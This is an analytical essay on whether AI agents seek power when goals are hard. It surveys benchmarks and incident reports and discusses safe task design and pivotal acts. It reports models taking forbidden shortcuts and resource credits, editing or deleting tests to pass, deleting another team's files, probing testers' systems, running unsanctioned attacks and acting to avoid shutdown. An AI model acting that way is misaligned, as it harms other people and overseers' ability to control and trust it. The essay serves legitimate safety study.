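The benchmark also can't test the claim about hard goals. Azarm and colleagues chose tasks that a model could complete without seeking power, and they counted only power-seeking that went beyond the needs of the task. The threshold was therefore never above $V(e)$, and the results describe how models choose when they have a good-enough plan that needs no extra power. The models nearly always took such a plan. By contrast, the coin-tossing agent in the six-step model invested first in half of its successes even at the easiest target.

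### Blocking the permitted route

Another experiment did make a goal unreachable by permitted means. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is about to run out, and the model can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the model can submit a job to a cluster of processors through a larger-quota account that it isn't supposed to use. Other shortcuts involve disabling shutdown controls or overriding a maintenance pause.

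In tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure was open, and in 37 (18%) when it was blocked. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference while the official procedure remained open. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in 0.5% if it didn't.

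This is the best available evidence that models acquire resources more when they need them, but it compares only two levels of difficulty, and its figures combine taking credits and processor time with shortcuts that acquire nothing. The effect also varied between models. Across all conditions, two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

The blocked version tests the claim about agents separately from the claim about plans. Models could complete the task only by going around the official procedure. Yet in 82% of runs they took no shortcut, and mostly left the task unfinished. In the budget task, for instance, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and stopped. So even when every good-enough plan breaks a rule, a model may leave the task unfinished instead of following one.

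In the same situation, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took exactly the 500 credits that were missing, as a satisficer that avoids unnecessary acquisition would. A model trying to make the budget as safe as possible would have had a reason to take more. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and found that in most of them the model had tried the official procedure first.

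*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger effect of pressure. Each of its 5,874 tasks offers a safe tool and a forbidden one that would do the same job, and resource acquisition is one of the categories of forbidden capability. The safe tool always returns an error, while messages to the model become more and more insistent about deadlines, money or other concerns. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the forbidden tool 79% of the time. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's rate from 16% to 59%, although the tool's description still warned of the consequences.

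The two results on pressure may be compatible. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raised the stakes only while the official procedure still worked, so the models could still succeed honestly. In PropensityBench, the safe tool fails from the start. Pressure may matter mainly once the permitted means have failed, but testing this would require an experiment that varies both the pressure and whether those means work. PropensityBench doesn't vary difficulty, because the goal can't be achieved honestly at any level of pressure.

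### Tasks that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two collections of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects when one test expected a wrong answer, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter algorithm problems where one test expected a wrong answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Since every task is impossible, these rates can't show how cheating changes as a feasible task gets harder.

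Some models cheated much less when they had an acceptable way to fail. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for human attention, which cut cheating on the contradictory software tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In a small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when they could also report the obstacle. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

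Azarm and colleagues recount a similar result from chess. In 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to win against a chess engine, and agents that were losing manipulated the game. This supports the earlier warning that a general system asked to win at chess has more plans available than a program that can only choose moves. Chess would also suit a direct test, because experimenters can set the engine's strength and let the agent ask for more thinking time, rent processors or edit the board.

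The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by asking them to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that a set-up mistake made one of these tests unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. Unlike editing a test file, this was an attempt to gain new access, so it counts as attempted resource acquisition as well as cheating.

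### Cheating as evidence about power-seeking

A model can cheat by changing what counts as success, without increasing what it can do. If a grader accepts a faked result, an agent may meet a goal far beyond its endowment without acquiring any resources. Suppose 50 plans pass an impossible programming test, 40 by editing the test file and ten by breaking into the grading server. Only the ten that break into the server, or 20%, acquire anything, even though no honest plan can pass. A high rate of cheating therefore doesn't imply a high rate of power-seeking.

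*SysAdmin* measures both power-seeking and specification gaming, so the two can be compared within one benchmark. The table gives each model's rate of power-seeking, corrected for the judge's errors, and its average specification gaming score, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Power-seeking | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 0.084 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 0.022 |
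| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 0.027 |
| Grok 4 | 0.8% | 0.018 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | 0.089 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.005 |

The two rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.04, although seven models are too few to establish much. The scoring also reduces the overlap between the measures, because the judge assigned each action to only one category. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to restore a connection to a website. It set up a local server with a copy of the page that the test expected and redirected the site's address to it. The judge counted this only as specification gaming because the extra server was a means of fooling the test. A direct test would have to record both the gaming and the acquisition of the extra server.

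Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on what it calls ordinary tasks. As of early December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The published rates are averages over 25 scenarios, with no breakdown by difficulty.

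Some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating does take things from other people. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. But free space was the goal, so even an honest agent would have had to gain some.

Evidence about unauthorized access is more relevant to power-seeking. A supply-chain attack, for example, tampers with software that others rely on, which can give an attacker access to many systems at once. In September 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* described tests in which GPT-6 Astra only had to complete a simulated cybersecurity exercise. With its cyber safeguards switched off, it attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. This comparison is between models,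 so it doesn't establish whether harder exercises lead to more attacks.

AISI found that every model in its study of cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, but it saw no clear trend with capability. It suspects that training methods matter more. Greater capability might also make it easier both to solve a task honestly and to find a way round it, which would have opposite effects on cheating. Testing one model on the same goal at different levels of difficulty would help to separate these effects.

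### Whether models stop at good enough

Most of these experiments can't distinguish a satisficer from a maximizer. When the only results are pass and fail, an agent that wants a pass and one that wants the best result behave the same. To tell them apart, experimenters would have to vary the passing threshold and see whether the model's effort changes with it.

In some of the runs reported in *SysAdmin*, Azarm and colleagues warned models that they would be shut down if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 often compared its pass rate with this figure and went back to repair earlier tasks if it fell short, for example at 69%. It did this much more often when threatened with shutdown. This looks like satisficing with a threshold of 70%. The judge counted it as self-preservation, although the model tried to avoid shutdown by doing more of its assigned work.

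Grok 4 Fast tried hard tasks for four or five turns and then moved on, so it completed at most 43% of tasks but hardly ever gamed one. This resembles the way Simon's agents lower their aspirations. GPT-5.2 struggled with one server for 15 turns and then deleted the test script, which is closer to widening the search than to lowering aspirations.

A model may also stop early because it fails to use an ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models could estimate a block's height from noisy measurements fairly well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Such a model may settle for a poor result without having a threshold that the result meets. If so, its restraint could disappear as models improve, which is what the commenter who disagreed with Jemal Young predicted.

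Models seem to find more shortcuts when they search more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training models to reason by reinforcement learning substantially increased specification gaming, and that models exploited flaws more often when they put more effort into reasoning. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan might likewise behave well when its search is short but badly when it is long.

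Reports from everyday use suggest that agents often do more than people ask. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. A classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, 6.6% as unauthorized access and 6.0% as reward hacking. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents misbehave or how hard the tasks were. In October 2026, OpenAI also described misbehaviour by its own agents that it thought might come from excessive persistence. A satisficing agent can be overeager, because it can meet its threshold and still take unnecessary steps. But overeagerness is evidence against the idea that current agents reliably choose the plan that takes the least effort.

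Most recorded misbehaviour falls well short of an attempt to gain lasting power. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that involve both overreach and deception. No agent in those cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, used to be a stock example of a harmless-sounding goal that could end in catastrophe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that was given this goal and turned the Solar System, including Earth, into computing hardware. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof. He said he did so "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

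The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. There are no reports that Claude tried to acquire computing power or access while working on the proof. Ngo had guessed that the argument about curing cancer would fail for this problem, and he seems to have been right.

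Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, but its relative difficulty depends on what Claude had to work with, including Alpöge's guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in a simpler area of mathematics and then guided the work to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. Claude also had whatever computing Alpöge could give it as an employee of the company that makes Claude. If it used nothing else, the proof was within its endowment.

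Certainty also took few resources, because several independent programs can easily check a Lean proof. Bostrom's AI, by contrast, might keep building computers to rule out ever smaller doubts. Yates pointed out that experts still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was really the Riemann hypothesis. Running the same checks again can't settle that, so people examined the statement. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

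The proof shows that at least one good-enough plan for a famously hard goal didn't involve seizing resources. It doesn't show how common such plans were, or what Claude would have done with too little computing power and a way to take more. Researchers could find out by giving a model easier theorems to prove, trying each with ample, barely sufficient and insufficient computing power, and recording whether the model asks for more, takes more without permission, fakes a proof or gives up.

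## Which tasks can safely be given to a mildly optimizing system?

The safest tasks are well within the agent's existing abilities and resources, have a definite end, allow some risk of failure and need little access to the outside world. The agent does not need to acquire more resources for such a task, although its selection rule may still permit it to. Much of the thinking about such tasks comes from Yudkowsky, who asked how people might use a very capable AI without trusting it to run the world.

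### Task-directed AI

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities, that carries out a series of limited orders from humans. Bostrom calls this a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A genie can ask its users questions before and during a task, and it needs only enough power for that task. If the task is to cure cancer, for example, its users have to explain what counts as doing so safely, but not everything that people value. Arbital suggests that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The main drawback is moral hazard, because whoever gives the orders can keep using the genie's power for their own ends.

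Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the example of painting all the cars on Earth pink, a task that has a definite end but requires a lot of resources. It therefore proposes an AI that can acquire resources, but seeks no more than the job needs and checks with its user before taking any new ones.

This rule hardly limits the agent when tasks are easy, because the agent rarely needs anything new. In the comments on *Task-directed AGI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that involving people in every longer-term decision would quickly become impractical, especially if they need other AI systems to help them decide. If each decision requires ten further decisions, there are 10,000 of them four levels down. Christiano would have the AI predict what people would say and ask them only occasionally. He expects most wrong predictions to be harmless. Yudkowsky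 thinks reliably predicting human judgment is much harder than building an AI that avoids unnecessary side effects and reports the large ones.

Other obstacles on Arbital's list apply to easy tasks as well:

- **Identifying the goal.** An AI that learns "strawberry" from a person pressing a button might learn to get the button pressed instead. A commenter describes a robot that had to put a block in a slot. It held the block far from the slot, in a position where its cameras made the block look inserted.
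- **Staying close to the examples.** The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit the rule "odd numbers", but "odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative. Similarly, a conservative planner would make a burrito by cooking, not with nanotechnology.
- **Limiting side effects.** An agent that tries to reduce its impact as far as possible is still a maximizer, and might freeze everything around it to prevent change.
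- **Stopping.** An abort button has to stop any machines the AI has built as well as the AI itself.

Arbital's *Limited AGI* considers restricting the AI's abilities. One obstacle is that becoming more capable helps with so many goals that designers would have to counteract this incentive in many places. A general system also doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't simply weaken one. Limits on access, money and time are easier to set because they don't require separating one skill from another.

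### Four conditions for a suitable task

The target should be well below $V(e)$, the most the agent can achieve from its endowment. How far below depends on the selection rule. In the six-step model, an agent that avoids investing can safely be given any target up to 6, but one that tries to finish quickly is certain not to invest only if the target is 1. For a quantilizer, developers also need to know how often actions drawn from the base distribution succeed, because the limit on expected harm loosens as success becomes rarer.

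The task should also be limited in space, time and effort, and the effort limit should cover any helpers the agent creates. The deadline should be chosen carefully, because a distant one gives the agent time to gather resources it doesn't need, and a tight one reduces what it can achieve without extra resources.

The required probability of success should be modest, because demanding more certainty has the same effect as raising the target. Finally, the agent should have only the access that the task requires. But access is part of the agent's endowment, so removing too much can make an easy task hard.

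### A shop's sales

Suppose a shop sells £500,000 of goods a year, and its owner asks an agent to raise sales by 2%, or £10,000, by the end of next year. The agent has £5,000 to spend and can email customers, reorder stock and buy local advertising. On average, emails would add £12,000 to sales, better stock control £8,000 and advertising £15,000. The agent can add £35,000 in total, or 7%, so the task has a relative difficulty of 0.29 (£10,000/£35,000). If the owner lets it only email customers, the relative difficulty rises to 0.83 (£10,000/£12,000).

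Sales also vary by chance. If this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of £15,000, the agent has to aim higher to be confident of a £10,000 rise.

| Required chance of a 2% rise | Average rise the agent must plan for | Relative difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £10,000 | 0.29 |
| 80% | £22,600 | 0.65 |
| 95% | £34,700 | 0.99 |
| 99% | £44,900 | 1.28 |

If the requirement is set at 99%, the agent can't meet it with its present means, even though the owner still wants only a 2% rise. The owner could make the task easier by comparing the shop with similar ones nearby, which would filter out changes that affect them all.

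Repeating an easy task can also make it hard. If emails, stock control and advertising can raise sales to at most 7% above today's level, the agent can manage three annual rises of 2%, but a fourth would require sales 8.2% above today's level.

Even the original task has bad solutions. The agent could add unrequested items to customers' orders or record sales that never happened, and neither requires more resources. A conservative planner would instead use methods that honest shopkeepers already use.

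Now suppose the owner asks the agent to make the shop the national market leader on the same £5,000 budget. If the current leader sells £2 billion of goods a year, the shop has to add almost £2 billion in annual sales, about 57,000 times what the agent can add. Even if the shop's sales doubled every year and the leader's stayed the same, catching up would take 12 years. Any successful plan has to bring in money, staff or other businesses from outside, which it could do through investors and mergers, or through fraud and break-ins at competitors.

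The agent could also cheat by defining the market so narrowly that the shop already leads it. If the owner forbids both outside money and redefining the market this way, there is probably no good-enough plan, and the agent should report this and stop. The goal also has no definite end if the shop has to *remain* the leader, because competitors can keep responding.

### When the estimate is wrong

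Developers have to estimate what an agent can achieve before they give it a task. Let $\hat d$ be the estimated relative difficulty, and suppose the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that the task is beyond the agent's endowment is then

$$P(t > V(e)) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln \hat d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If estimates are within a factor of two about two-thirds of the time, $\sigma$ is roughly $\ln 2$. A task with an estimated difficulty of 0.5 then has a 16% chance of being out of reach, and one with an estimate of 0.25 has a 2.3% chance. For the shop, the chance is about 3.5% if the owner accepts even odds of success and 26% if the owner requires 80%.

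Someone who gives an agent 1,000 tasks at an estimated difficulty of 0.25 should therefore expect about 23 to be out of reach. The agent may discover this late. If half of the shop's email addresses are out of date, for example, it might not realize it is behind until November, when little time is left for honest methods. The owner can check progress in June and give the agent an acceptable way to report failure, which reduced forbidden shortcuts in tests of current models.

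Developers can also underestimate an agent. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a $1 million prize. A developer who shared these views might have rejected the task as hopeless or supplied far more computing power than it needed.

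An agent acts on its own estimate of its abilities, so one that underestimates itself may acquire resources for a task it could have completed without them.

### Supplying the resources in advance

If a goal is too hard for an agent's endowment, its developers can enlarge the endowment, as they often do when using AI on hard problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, or break down, in finite time. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI supplied the computing power, so the agents didn't have to find it themselves.

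But supplying resources gives the agent the power it would otherwise have to acquire. In the six-step model, the original agent falls far short of a target of 32 by work alone. An agent with a starting capacity of 6 can reach the target by work alone in six steps, but an agent in a hurry will still invest, because investing lets it finish in four. To remove the hurried agent's reason to invest, its owners have to widen the safety margin by raising its starting capacity to 11. The wider margin also gives the agent more power, because if it invests anyway, it can produce 352 units, compared with 32 for the original agent.

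How dangerous it is for the agent to acquire resources depends on what else it can do with them. Computers that can only check proofs are less useful for other purposes than cash or open internet access. Owners can also release resources in stages and take back what is left at the end. For the shop, an investor could approve each new branch separately instead of giving the agent £2 billion at the start. The agent would still be acquiring resources, but people would decide at each stage whether it gets more.

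### Splitting the work

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes dividing work among many AI services, each with a limited task. He gives language translation as an example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. He argues that a system can know a great deal about the world and still have a narrow task, and that developers can restrict the information and resources each service receives. On his account, even designing a complex product breaks down into subtasks that don't require a single agent with broad goals. People can oversee the work as it passes between services, and services can check one another.

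Splitting a task doesn't by itself make it less demanding. Suppose an owner divides a 1,000-page translation among five agents. If each has its own hardware and can translate 200 pages in a week, each part has a relative difficulty of 1. If they share one machine that can translate 200 pages a week in total, each agent can manage only 40 pages and the relative difficulty is still 5. Splitting helps in the first case because the owner has supplied five times the resources. The split also means no single agent controls all of them.

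Each part also has to be more reliable than the whole. If a project depends on all 20 of its services, and each has an independent 95% chance of success, the project has only a 36% chance. To raise the project's chance to 95%, each service needs a chance of about 99.7%. Dividing an ordinary task can therefore create many tasks that require much more certainty, unless people can detect failures and repeat the work.

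The combined plan may also be dangerous even if none of its parts looks dangerous. If the goal is to make the shop a market leader, one service might list the suppliers that competitors depend on, another might negotiate exclusive contracts and a third might decide when to sign them. Together, the contracts could put every competitor out of business, although no service had that goal. Someone has to review the whole plan as well as its parts. Drexler writes that his approach reduces the problems of controlling AGI but doesn't solve them. He also calls for more research on how to keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

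### Lowering the target

The most direct solution is to ask for less. The shop's owner could settle for a 2% rise, and the six-step agent's owner could accept 6 units instead of 32. Each agent could then reach its goal with the resources it already has, but its owner would lose most of the benefit they wanted.

Lowering the target far enough makes AI useless. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that some tasks can't be made easier without defeating their purpose. As part of this argument, he points out that a sponge is very safe but doesn't stop anyone else from destroying the world.

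### The dispute over pivotal acts

A pivotal act is one that greatly changes humanity's long-term prospects for the better. Arbital's *Pivotal act* says that neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis would count, because dangerous AI could still follow. Using a limited AI to simulate 50 researchers at 10,000 times real-time speed would count. In one month, each simulated researcher could do more than 800 years of work on AI safety.

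In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that such an act is necessary. If the leading developer builds only weak, safe systems, others will eventually build stronger ones, and he expects five of them to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Someone therefore has to use AI to stop them. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks a weak system couldn't do it, because if one could, people could already do it without AI. Even a system designed to be safe would therefore have to be powerful enough to kill everybody, and its builders would have to rely on its design to prevent that.

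A task can be easy relative to an agent's capability and still be unsafe to assign. An extremely capable AI might be able to destroy every GPU with the means it already has. It wouldn't need to acquire more, but its existing means would be dangerous. The other conditions would also be hard to meet, because the task covers the whole world, requires near-complete success and involves acting against people who would resist.

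The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people could already do anything a safe AI could do. In his discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky applied this claim to literature reviews, saying that if help with those could save the world, people should spend at least $50 million on it right away. Shah thought spending this much on assistants for researchers wasn't a crazy idea, though he agreed it wasn't the main issue. But AI can make some work possible that people couldn't do at any realistic price. For example, Williams notes that the Riemann proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

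Yudkowsky saw the proof as a warning. Williams quotes him comparing it to a private company announcing that it had "produced a million tons of 15% enriched uranium". Claude apparently produced the proof without seizing resources, but this doesn't show that an AI used in the same way could stop someone else from building a dangerous AI.

Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that no single act has to eliminate the risk from unaligned AI. He thinks aligned AI can reduce that risk by advancing safety research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI could exploit to grow quickly. He expects AI to become very useful for this work before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He also expects early systems to complete large projects by combining skills learned on smaller tasks, much as Drexler proposes.

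Many small improvements can add up to a large reduction in risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone builds an AI that causes a catastrophe. Over ten years, the total risk is 65%. If ten separate measures each cut the annual risk by a tenth, the ten-year risk falls to 30%, although none of the measures is pivotal. Yudkowsky could reply that the annual risk won't stay at 10% as more developers gain the ability to build such systems. Small measures would then have to take effect faster than the danger grows.

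Christiano also thinks the search for pivotal acts leads to bad plans. A laboratory powerful enough to destroy the world's GPUs could also impose a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that the intention to shut down other projects by force harms the institutions that hold it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he suggests that many people and institutions could achieve the same change of course together. This would require more coordination but involve less extreme risk.

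Safety research is the most important test of these replies because its tasks vary widely in difficulty. With a fixed amount of computing power and no access to the outside world, an AI could look for errors in a proof or repeat a published experiment. Designing a much more capable AI that people can trust is far harder, and Yudkowsky doubts that people could check the result. Christiano answers that in almost every field of research, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. If so, people could give AI much of the hard work while keeping each task limited. But he acknowledges that this would also speed up progress on AI capabilities, and that faster research won't by itself solve the problem.
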